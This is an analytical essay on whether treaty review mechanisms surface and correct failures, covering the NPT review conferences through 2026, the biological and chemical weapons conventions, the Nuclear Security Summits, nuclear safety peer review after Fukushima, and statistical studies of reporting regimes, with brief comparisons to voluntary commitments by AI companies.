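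The 2010 conference avoided some of these disputes by splitting its final document. The president, Libran Cabactulan of the Philippines, issued the review of the past five years on his own responsibility. The members adopted only the 64-point action plan by consensus, so they made new commitments without agreeing on how well they had kept earlier ones.

Two groups independently monitored what happened next. One was Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, with support from the Swiss government. In *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report*, Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson (2015) rated each action red, yellow or green, using public sources up to February 2015.

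| Part of the plan | Actions | Red: no concrete progress | Yellow: limited progress | Green: states making progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 22 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Non-proliferation | 24 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | 18 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The rows differ partly because some actions required more of states than others. Gandenberger and colleagues noted that most of the non-proliferation actions asked states to "stay the course", so a state could earn a green light by continuing what it was already doing. The disarmament actions more often required the five nuclear-weapon states to change their policies, but many used vague verbs such as "encourage" and "continue efforts", which made progress hard to measure.

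The James Martin Center, an American research institute, used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. This agreement matters because Reaching Critical Will campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons and might have judged the five harshly. The Center's report, *Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions* (Mukhatzhanova, 2014), broke the disarmament actions into more specific indicators and judged each in words, because numerical scores did not seem feasible. It described overall progress as "very limited".

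Mukhatzhanova also came close to testing for added effect, finding that states had started or planned many of the completed measures before they adopted the plan. States made little or no progress on most actions that required a significant change in behaviour. The greatest progress was on New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which the two presidents had signed a month before the 2010 conference. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which states keep the promises that require little new of them.

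Britain did announce a new cut in October 2010, to no more than 180 warheads. Rauf (2026) points out in *The Bomb Wins Again* that it has since raised its ceiling.

The plan had almost no deadlines, so the two sides could read it differently. The nuclear-weapon states treated it as a long-term programme, while many others expected results by the 2015 review conference. The members did set a date for one recommendation, a 2012 conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The organisers postponed it without setting a new date, and Egypt walked out of the 2013 preparatory meeting in protest. The deadline made the failure easy to see, but even after Egypt's public protest, the conference had still not taken place by 2015.

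The action plan also asked the five to report on disarmament in 2014 and to agree on a standard form. They did both, but the form required only common headings, not particular figures. *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (Hartwell, 2026) compared the reports they submitted to the 2022 conference. The United States gave the size of its stockpile, Britain and France gave upper limits, and Russia and China gave no national totals. The five had also produced a glossary of 227 nuclear terms. A shared vocabulary could help future negotiators, but Gandenberger and colleagues noted that the action plan had not asked for a glossary.

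### Four weeks in New York

None of the three preparatory meetings for the 2026 conference agreed on anything of substance. In 2023, Russia and Iran objected even to including the chair's factual summary in the official papers. The working group on improving the review process also failed to reach consensus. Members could reform the process only by consensus, the same rule that made it hard to reach conclusions.

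The conference opened on 27 April, and American and Israeli attacks on Iran were a major source of conflict. The two countries had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and begun attacking Iran again in February 2026. On the first day, the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to leave more time for negotiation by circulating a first draft on 5 May, at the start of the second week. He then issued four revised drafts, the last at midnight as the final day began. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight.

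Much of the deleted text concerned disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that Viet removed or weakened, including references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states modernising or expanding their arsenals, and wording on a successor to New START. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that these states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. In the last draft, Viet called on the five states only to hold a "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks.

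The consensus rule had therefore shaped the text well before anyone could formally block it. To avoid objections, Viet also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme and a reference to safety principles for Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The deletions angered South Korea, Japan and several European states, and still did not secure an agreement.

The wording about Iran remained in dispute. The first draft had noted "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Viet removed this phrase, which the American delegation had opposed, from the first revision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026). Paragraph 15 of the last draft, bracketed to show that members had not agreed on it, contained the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the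 United States insisted on criticising Iran by name. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks.

Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, describes Viet's decision on the evening of 22 May. Viet announced that there was no consensus instead of presenting a draft for adoption, which would have forced any opponent to object in public. He said this allowed him to remain neutral. It also meant that no government had to go on record as blocking the agreement, although American and Iranian diplomats blamed each other's countries in their closing speeches.

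The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving the review as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected, so the proposal also failed. The section would have had the nuclear-weapon states discuss their national reports with other members. Viet had already weakened it by limiting the discussion to the next five-year cycle and moving it to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations.

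This was the first time three conferences in a row had ended without agreement. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over the proposed Middle East conference, and CIRGOM, a centre at Laval University in Canada, reports that Britain and Canada also objected. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document over its references to Zaporizhzhia. Other members were disappointed with the draft but prepared to accept it, so Russia's responsibility was unusually clear.

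Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that if the dispute over Iran had not prevented agreement at the 2026 conference, another dispute might have. Elbahtimy found that by the last day, many of the treaty's traditional supporters did not care whether the weakened text passed.

### What the lack of a document means

A review conference may lead someone to expose a breach or change their conduct whether or not its members adopt a final document, but news reports usually describe a conference without one as a failure.

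Hartwell and Spilman find no clear relationship between consensus documents and progress. The 1995 conference did not agree on a review, but it made the treaty permanent. The 1990 conference also ended without a declaration, but Hartwell and Spilman note that proposals made there later contributed to stronger inspection rules. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War was probably a much bigger reason for those rules. In 2010 the members adopted a plan, but five years later there had been no concrete progress on half of its disarmament actions.

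A review document can also leave out which states may have broken their commitments. In his 2010 review, Cabactulan recorded that "numerous" members were concerned about non-compliance, but he did not name the states in question (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Materials from Previous Review Conferences*, 2026). The speeches gave more information about which governments had broken their promises.

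At the 2026 conference, delegates publicly accused Iran of failing to cooperate with inspectors and accused the nuclear-weapon states of ignoring their duty to disarm. They did not need an agreed document to do either. The conference publicised Iran's failure but did not uncover it, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear agency, had already found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2025.

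### What the inspectors check

The IAEA works separately from the review conferences. Each treaty member without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement that places all its nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. The state declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration using their own measurements, seals and cameras. By 2026 only three of these members, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia, had no such agreement in force. States can also accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to find undeclared material and activities.

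If inspectors find a serious problem, they report it to the agency's board, which can find a state in non-compliance by a majority vote that the accused state cannot veto. The board can ask the state to correct the problem. It can also suspend technical assistance and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. According to NTI, the board has found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

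That is a much stronger record of exposing failures than the conferences have, but it does not guarantee that the failures are corrected. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. In Iran, the agency lost track of some nuclear material because of the military attacks, so a check that works in peacetime may fail when inspectors can no longer reach the sites.

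The treaty has no equivalent check on disarmament. Nobody inspects the five nuclear-weapon states on behalf of the other members or has the authority to declare that one of them has stopped negotiating in good faith. The United States and Russia inspected each other's forces under New START, a separate bilateral treaty, but Russia stopped the inspections in 2022 and New START expired in February 2026. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

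The national reports cannot fill this gap. If Russia leaves out its warhead total, other governments can complain, but they have no right to send inspectors to count them. Even complete reports would not settle whether a government was negotiating in good faith, because that depends partly on its intentions.

### Are the promises more than words?

Defenders of the conferences argue that an agreed text provides a common standard. Hartwell and Spilman think specific commitments can pressure governments by creating benchmarks for later assessment. The two groups that monitored the 2010 plan could do so because the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted 22 written disarmament actions. Without the plan, those states could more easily have dismissed any list of missing measures as the monitors' own wishes.

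The conferences also let smaller states question the most powerful ones in public. In 2026, the United States tried to remove wording that supported the test-ban treaty, but most members defended the treaty and the wording stayed in the last draft. None of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states has openly conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1996. The conferences have helped keep the norm against testing visible, though the test-ban treaty also has its own monitoring network, which makes a test much harder to hide.

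Elbahtimy argues that a treaty depends partly on governments' continued acceptance and investment, and that repeated failures to agree on a document weaken both, so he disagrees that this treaty can manage well without agreed documents. His argument is plausible but hard to test. Inspectors kept working after the failures of 2005, 2015 and 2022, and the damage he fears might become visible only when a government is deciding whether to leave.

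The main criticism is that governments praise the treaty without doing what it requires. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that "rhetorical support for the NPT remains strong, but follow-through has been weak". Article VI requires every member to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states is negotiating to limit or reduce its arsenal, and all are modernising their weapons. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal. Rauf reports that the American delegation argued at the end of the conference that the treaty was about non-proliferation and was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

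Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, and Rauf is a former IAEA official who strongly supports disarmament, so their judgements about motives deserve some caution. But the facts about arsenals and expired treaties do not depend on their views, and the United Nations also recorded the weakening of the drafts.

The record on the spread of nuclear weapons is much better. Chatham House notes that far fewer states have them than analysts feared in the 1960s. The number of states with an additional protocol in force, which allows stricter inspections, also rose from 102 in 2010 to 144 by 2026. The 2010 conference encouraged this, but the IAEA and individual governments did too, so the increase does not show how much the conference contributed. Alliances, inspections and the cost of a weapons programme may explain most states' restraint better than the five-yearly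 review conferences do.

Good relations between the major powers may also explain both the agreed documents and the arms reductions. The 1980 conference failed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while the 2010 conference succeeded after Russia and the United States had signed New START. The pattern is far from perfect, since the superpowers cooperated at the 1985 conference despite enormous arsenals, and the 2022 conference came close to agreement during a war in Europe. Still, it would be a mistake to credit a final document with reductions the same governments had already decided to make.

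AI reviews have a similar gap between what people promise and what anyone can check. The AI summits have also produced general declarations without naming those who missed earlier commitments, so outside groups have had to keep the records. But the nuclear treaty legally binds its member states, and a state that wants to leave must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council. Many AI promises are voluntary pledges that a company can drop or rewrite on its own, as Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment. Still, a company cannot veto an outside scorecard, and governments can bind it by law. No government has that power over the five nuclear-weapon states, so AI companies could face a much stronger check on their most important promises if governments chose to impose one.

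## Review in other weapons and nuclear safety agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has no inspectors. The convention and three other agreements differ in who supplies the evidence, how specific the promises are and whether one member can block a conclusion, so comparing them gives some idea of which of these features matter.

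### Biological weapons and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The convention has no organisation to enforce it, only a support office with four staff, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

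The first review conference opened in Geneva on 3 March 1980, as newspapers were reporting a suspicious anthrax outbreak. The outbreak had killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt mentioned a germ accident in October 1979, and that more details followed in early 1980. American analysts re-examined their satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

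According to the United Nations disarmament yearbook (1981), most delegates in Geneva said they were satisfied with the convention, but Sweden wanted a committee that could send experts to suspicious sites. Soviet delegates saw no need to worry about problems that did not exist, and Britain argued that nobody could call the complaints procedure deficient when nobody had used it. However, the lack of complaints did not show that states were complying, because a weapons programme that stayed secret would not produce any.

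On 17 March the American government asked the Soviet government about the outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Three days later the Soviet government blamed meat from infected cattle, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department* (1980). The next day the conference adopted its final declaration by consensus. Members reaffirmed their "strong determination" to prevent the use of germs as weapons and noted that nobody had complained to the Security Council. They agreed that any member could ask for a meeting of experts, but put off the question of whether the consultation procedure was adequate until "an appropriate time". Several members had stated that they had no biological weapons, as the Soviet government did in 1975. The conference welcomed these statements and urged other members to make them, saying that they increased confidence.

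The declaration does not mention Sverdlovsk. The American delegation raised the outbreak only after the conference had adopted the text, and the Soviet delegation repeated its claim that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. The conference did affect the timing of the accusation, because an American diplomat had told the Soviet foreign ministry that the matter had to come up before the meeting ended. But the Soviet Union could have blocked any declaration that accused it.

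The truth took another 12 years to come out. *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980) reported a week after the conference that Washington had decided to reject the Soviet explanation. The Soviet government kept investigators out of the city, and a Soviet doctor presented the official version at the second review conference in 1986. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, told the US Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He was an expert with no reason to protect the Soviet Union, but he relied heavily on evidence that the Soviet government controlled.

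The programme's exposure began in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to show that, after the American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, Soviet officials decided to continue the concealment and gave even their own president, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account. By February 1991 the American government had formally told Congress, in a report that Meselson quotes, that the Soviet Union was still violating the convention.

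Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth about the accident to George Bush in February 1992 and to the public in May. He also issued a decree promising that Russia would keep to the convention. Meselson's team could now visit the city. They compared the victims' locations with wind records and found that nearly all the victims had been inside a narrow plume running from Compound 19, where maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Yeltsin's decree was a correction, though perhaps an incomplete one, since a senior Russian general was still denying the accident in 1998. The review conferences contributed far less to that correction than a defector and the collapse of the Soviet state did.

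### Annual declarations and procedural deadlock

At their 1986 conference, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed a declaration, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures*. Participation has since risen. In CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, counted 106 declarations in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed that year's declaration.

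No official body analyses the declarations, members can withhold their own from the public, and the forms require too little detail to establish whether a member is complying. Guthrie identifies a more modest benefit, which is that officials have to find out what their own country's laboratories are doing to fill in the forms. Companies reported a similar benefit after completing the OECD's questionnaire on AI. But the Soviet government already knew the purpose of Biopreparat, its nominally civilian weapons organisation, and filling in a form would not have made the government more honest about it.

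The BWC's members now have trouble even holding a meeting. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a planned three days of talks. They could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and finished on the first day after setting dates for 2026 (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) traces the problem to Russian objections about how observers may take part. Because decisions require consensus, one government's objection had left every annual meeting since 2022 with little to do except schedule the next round.

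The same rule helped end negotiations on a legally binding protocol in 2001, when the United States would not accept one. A working group has been trying again since 2023. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the group's members had provisionally agreed on about nine-tenths of a draft report, but the chair had set aside some of the hardest questions, including where consensus should apply in future. Guthrie also gives the convention some credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many people feared. That may well be right, but it supports the ban itself, and the review conferences could still have been just as ineffective.

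### Chemical weapons and inspected destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has almost the same members as the biological treaty but far stronger checks. Members declare their stockpiles to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors compare the declarations with what they find and watch the weapons being destroyed. Eight countries declared a total of just over 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American.

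The Chemical Weapons Convention set a deadline of April 2007 for destroying chemical weapons stockpiles and allowed extensions up to April 2012. Russia and the United States missed both dates. Because the treaty specified tonnages and dates, and inspectors measured progress, neither government could plausibly claim to be on time. In December 2011 the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the destruction continue. In return, the late countries had to set a planned completion date and report regularly on their progress. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, nearly three months before the date it had set.

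This is the clearest correction in any of the four agreements, though it came 11 years late. It also fits the managerial theory well, because both countries needed special plants to destroy the weapons safely, and other governments helped pay for Russia's. It is harder to establish how much the treaty added, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, long before the treaty existed. The treaty may have mattered more for keeping the work going and giving each government a reason to believe that the other was also destroying its weapons.

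However, members failed to agree on a final document at the five-yearly review conferences in 2018 and May 2023, mainly because of disputes about Syria. Less than two months after the second failure, inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. The treaty reached its main goal even though its conferences made it look as if it was collapsing.

### Syria as a test of detection and response

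In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then negotiated a deal with Russia, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried the last of the declared material out of the country in June 2014. The threat of force did at least as much as any review to bring about the removal.

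Syria's declaration was also incomplete. OPCW experts found traces of undeclared chemicals and repeatedly asked about them, and the government amended its declaration many times without resolving the main questions. Meanwhile, its forces continued to use chemical weapons. A joint UN and OPCW team held the government responsible for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November, Russia used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate.

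Under the biological treaty, that would probably have ended the matter. But the OPCW's members can decide by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its investigators then attributed further attacks to the Syrian air force, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote, the first time they had done this to any member.

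The OPCW therefore passed the surfacing test by naming the government, the weapon and the date of the attack despite opposition from a powerful member. But Bashar al-Assad's government did not correct its violations. It lost its vote in the OPCW and still hid parts of its chemical weapons programme until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. In 2025 the new authorities let OPCW teams in, and the organisation said it wanted to examine more than 100 sites that Assad's government had not declared. Majority voting had made it much easier to name the offender, but embarrassment was not enough to make a government comply when it was fighting for survival and had Russia's protection.

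### Pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

Leaders at the Nuclear Security Summits made voluntary promises, as companies have done at the AI summits. Barack Obama held the first summit in Washington in April 2010 to keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Three more followed, about two years apart, in Seoul, The Hague and Washington. Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) describe the joint communiqués as more symbolic than substantive. Most of the progress came from "house gifts", the national pledges that Obama asked each leader to bring. Governments could not block or weaken each other's pledges, because a pledge needed nobody else's consent.

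Two American nongovernmental groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, tracked the pledges countries made at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit. After one year, they found that countries had completed about 60 per cent of them (Arms Control Association, *Report on Status of NSS Commitments*, 2011). Shortly before the Seoul summit, Cann, Davenport and Balza put the figure at about 80 per cent, or roughly 54 of the 67 pledges made by 30 leaders (*The Nuclear Security Summit*, 2012).

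The two percentages may not be exactly comparable. In 2011 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another American group, reported just over 50 pledges from 29 countries at the first summit, so the list seems to have grown. Cann (2012) also explained that the information came mainly from open sources. These are enough to confirm that a country has ratified a treaty, but much less useful for judging whether guards at a storage site are better trained, which governments have good reasons to keep secret. Both groups supported the summits and wanted them to succeed.

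By the end of the Nuclear Security Summits, 53 states had taken more than 935 actions, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*. Such a total can count a training course and the removal of a bomb's worth of uranium as one action each. Cann warned that existing commitments "will not get the job done", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New Report Finds NSS Process on Track, But More Work To Do*. Because each country chose its own pledges, it could keep them all and still leave dangerous material poorly guarded.

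That choice also raises a more serious objection, that leaders only announced what they already planned to do. This is clearly true of some pledges. Russia shut its last plutonium-producing reactor in the week of the first summit, but it had agreed with the United States in the 1990s to close such reactors.

Ukraine is better evidence that the summits made a difference. In 2010, after resisting American requests for years, it promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul. The United States had also offered Ukraine a new research facility and replacement fuel, so the summit was not its only incentive, but the timing is hard to explain without it. Completion rates don't distinguish pledges like Ukraine's, which reversed its earlier position, from pledges like Russia's. To tell them apart, researchers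 would need to know what each government planned before Obama sent the invitations.

### After the last summit

The summits ended in April 2016, and Russia did not attend the last one. A week earlier, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) had warned that regular pledge-making might not continue. The leaders passed the work on to existing bodies, and a group of officials continued to meet. The International Atomic Energy Agency also holds a ministerial conference on nuclear security every few years, but leaders no longer have to announce something new in front of one another.

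The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material, found in 2020 that progress had slowed considerably. In 2023 it reported that conditions were getting worse in some respects. At the Agency's conference in 2024, ministers failed for the first time to agree on a joint declaration. The deadline theory would predict all this after the summits ended, but other things had changed too. The countries most willing to give up their uranium had already done so, and Russia's relations with the West had broken down over Ukraine.

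### Peer review and the Fukushima accident

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, relies on peer review. Every three years, each member writes a report on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants, and the other members read it and send questions. The members then divide into groups (six in 2011), where each country presents its report and answers questions from the group. *Kamerbrief verslagen conferenties CNS en nucleaire* (2011), a Dutch government letter to parliament, describes this procedure. In a survey for *Nuclear Safety*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, members rated writing the report and having a strong, independent regulator among the convention's most useful obligations.

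Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The convention requires an effective separation between regulation and promotion. This possible breach was visible on the government's organisation chart, so it could be found without inspectors or a defector.

The convention makes its debates confidential, so there is no public record of what Japan's peers said about the country before 2011. The nearest public evidence comes from a separate review in 2007, when the International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of foreign experts at Japan's invitation. The team raised the right subjects but did not treat them as urgent. It considered the regulator effectively independent, though it suggested making this clearer in law. It also recommended clarifying how the regulator shared its role with a second safety body, and taking a more systematic approach to accidents worse than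 those the plants were designed to withstand.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The operator had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, far above what the plant could withstand, but gave the regulator that figure only days before the accident. Foreign reviewers reading the regulator's report could hardly have known about it. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2017), from the APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, counts the regulator's failure among the main causes. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the International Atomic Energy Agency also blamed a widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable, which peer reviewers can challenge only if they don't share it.

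In 2012, Japan corrected the structural fault by replacing its regulator with one outside the ministry. An international team of 19 experts later found the new body independent and transparent but short of technical skill, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Fukushima accident and the Japanese investigations that followed are much more likely to have caused the change than anything Japan's peers had said.

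The convention itself changed less. At an IAEA conference in June 2011, after the worst nuclear accident in 25 years, participants called for improvements to the convention's transparency and peer review. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment that would have required safety upgrades at existing plants as well as new ones. In 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration of principles, though they agreed to report on it in their national reports.

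### Comparing the four agreements

The biological and chemical weapons conventions come closest to a fair comparison, because they have nearly the same members and disputes have recently paralysed the conferences of both. The chemical convention has inspectors and majority votes, and a far better record of finding failures. Part of that difference comes from the weapons themselves, since thousands of tonnes of nerve agent in bunkers are much easier to count than anthrax, which a laboratory can grow from a small sample. Even inspectors with the same powers might have missed some of the Soviet biological programme.

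These cases are also famous, which biases the evidence. Historians can describe the Soviet deception because a scientist defected, the state collapsed and an official's papers reached an American archive. If a weapons programme is still secret, no history describes it, and the treaty it violates looks successful. The bias can also make reviews look less effective than they are. If a foreign engineer at a closed meeting once persuaded a regulator to move its emergency generators uphill, and this prevented an accident, historians would have had no accident to write about. The four cases can show how a review may succeed or fail, but they are a poor guide to how often each happens.

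| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear Security Summits | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Conference about every five years; yearly declarations | Conference every five years; yearly meetings and regular inspections | About every two years, 2010 to 2016 | Every three years |
| Specificity of promises | Complete ban, but defensive research is legal | Complete ban, with declared tonnages and dates for destruction | Varied; the best had a clear result and a date | Mostly general duties |
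| Source of information | Members' own declarations; foreign intelligence | Declarations checked by inspectors | Governments' statements and open sources | Members' own reports, questioned by peers |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote | Each state chose its pledges; consensus for communiqués | Consensus in practice |
| Failures surfaced | Soviet programme, by the press, intelligence agencies and a defector | Missed deadlines; Syria's attacks and incomplete declaration | Unfinished pledges, by outside groups | None on the public record for Japan before 2011 |
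| Failures corrected | Russia renounced the programme in 1992, after the Soviet collapse | Declared stockpiles destroyed, up to 11 years late; Syria opened up only after Assad fell | About 80% of the first pledges complete by the second summit | Japan replaced its regulator after the accident |

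## Statistical studies of review in other fields

Historians often choose a case because something went badly wrong. Statistical studies can also include the states and companies that historians overlook, and compare those that faced more review with those that faced less or none. Researchers have made such comparisons for torture, bribery, human trafficking, money laundering and industrial pollution. Their studies do not cover AI companies, but several address added effect, which is the hardest of the four tests to apply to AI.

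### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when those who join a review differ from those who stay out in ways that affect the result. Suppose ten of twenty AI developers join a review scheme. At the start, both groups run half the safety tests they have promised. The ten that join have already budgeted for more testing, so they would improve a lot anyway. The scheme adds only 5 percentage points to the share of promised tests they run.

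| Share of promised tests run | Before | A year later without the scheme | A year later with the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies that join | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Ten companies that stay out | 50% | 55% | 55% |

After a year, the members are 20 points ahead of the non-members, but 15 of those points are due to differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Using a raw comparison would mean wrongly attributing all 20 points to the scheme.

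A common remedy, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. It removes any fixed gap between the groups, but it does not help here. The members improved by 25 points and the others by 5, so the method also gives an effect of 20 points. That estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme.

Choosing members by lottery would show the scheme's effect. If the scheme had room for only five of the ten willing companies in its first year and drew their names at random, those five would reach 75 per cent and the five on the waiting list 70. But governments and companies rarely join agreements by lottery. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* recommends analysing a state's decision to join the Convention against Torture together with its later conduct, because the same causes may explain both.

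The bias can also make a scheme look less effective than it is. If the worst offenders join to improve their image, their poor results may hide a real benefit.

### Self-reports on torture and women's rights

Members of the UN Convention against Torture must report regularly to a committee of ten independent experts, who question each government's delegation and then publish their concerns and recommendations. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Simmons and Creamer made the first systematic study of whether self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights. They found that torture tended to be less widespread in states that had been through more of this reporting and review.

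Creamer and Simmons think the reports work mainly by giving people inside the country something to use. Local groups send the committee their own "shadow reports", newspapers cover the hearings, and members of parliament raise the findings. Their paper *The Proof is in the Process* also documents governments learning how to comply, officials coming to accept the treaty's standards, and changes in the law.

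The two researchers reached a similar conclusion about women's rights. *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary from Simmons's law school, describes their work as showing that self-reporting produces better domestic policy. That is a strong causal claim to make when governments partly choose whether to report. The pair's earlier study, *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), found that whether a government reports on torture depends heavily on its commitment to human rights and its administrative capacity. A committed government might both file reports and reduce torture, even if nobody read the reports. Whether neighbouring countries reported also mattered, which slightly reduces the problem, because a government that reports for that reason is not necessarily more committed to human rights.

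Torture is also hard to measure. Governments hide it, so researchers rely on what monitors discover. If a review encourages victims to speak, recorded torture may rise while actual torture falls.

These results do not transfer easily to the Hiroshima reports on AI, because no committee publicly asks a company why an answer is vague. The torture studies measured the combined effect of self-reports and expert questioning, and the questioning may account for most of the effect.

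### How easy recommendations inflate success rates

In the Universal Periodic Review, UN members examine one another's human rights records. UPR Info, a nongovernmental organisation in Geneva, followed up more than 11,000 recommendations to 165 countries about midway between reviews. It reported in *Beyond Promises* (2014) that an apparently encouraging 48 per cent had led to at least partial action.

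This figure has no comparison group, so it includes everything governments would have done anyway. It also depends on what other governments recommended. Some recommendations call for a specific act, such as abolishing the death penalty, while others call for a state to "continue its efforts" on education. States accept the specific recommendations less often, and they can carry out the general ones without changing anything.

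Suppose a state carries out 90 per cent of the easy recommendations it receives and 10 per cent of the hard ones.

| | Easy recommendations carried out | Hard recommendations carried out | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% |
| Second review | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |

The overall rate falls by 24 points, although the state is as responsive as before. It has even carried out more hard recommendations, because its peers made more of them. A friendly government can raise the state's rate by asking for very little. Easy suggestions could likewise raise AI companies' results on a scorecard that counted how many suggestions they had followed.

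### Peer review and bribery abroad

Members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention must make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. The first phase of the convention's peer review covered the wording of members' laws, and the second covered how members applied those laws. The third phase, which began in 2010, examined whether members were punishing bribery, often case by case. For example, reviewers complained that 28 referrals to the Australian police had led to prosecutions in only one case.

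Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether this phase reduced bribery by foreign companies in Vietnam. They used annual surveys, which included 5,689 companies that entered the country after 2005. About 59 per cent of foreign investors there came from countries in the convention, which left many others to compare them with.

Asking companies directly about bribes would have given a misleading answer. After the third phase began, the share of companies from member countries that refused to answer a direct question rose from about 26 to 33 per cent. If most of the companies that refused were paying bribes, reported bribery would have fallen without any company changing its conduct.

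Jensen and Malesky therefore used a list experiment. They randomly divided the companies into two groups and asked each company how many steps on a list it had taken to get its business licence, but not which ones. One group's list had three harmless steps, such as following the instructions on a website. The other group's list added a fourth, paying an informal charge to speed things up.

Companies that saw the short list had taken an average of 1.629 steps, and those that saw the long list had taken 1.882. Each company saw a list chosen at random, so the difference of 0.253 means that about 25 per cent had paid a bribe. A company's answer revealed that it had paid a bribe only if it had taken all four steps, and few had.

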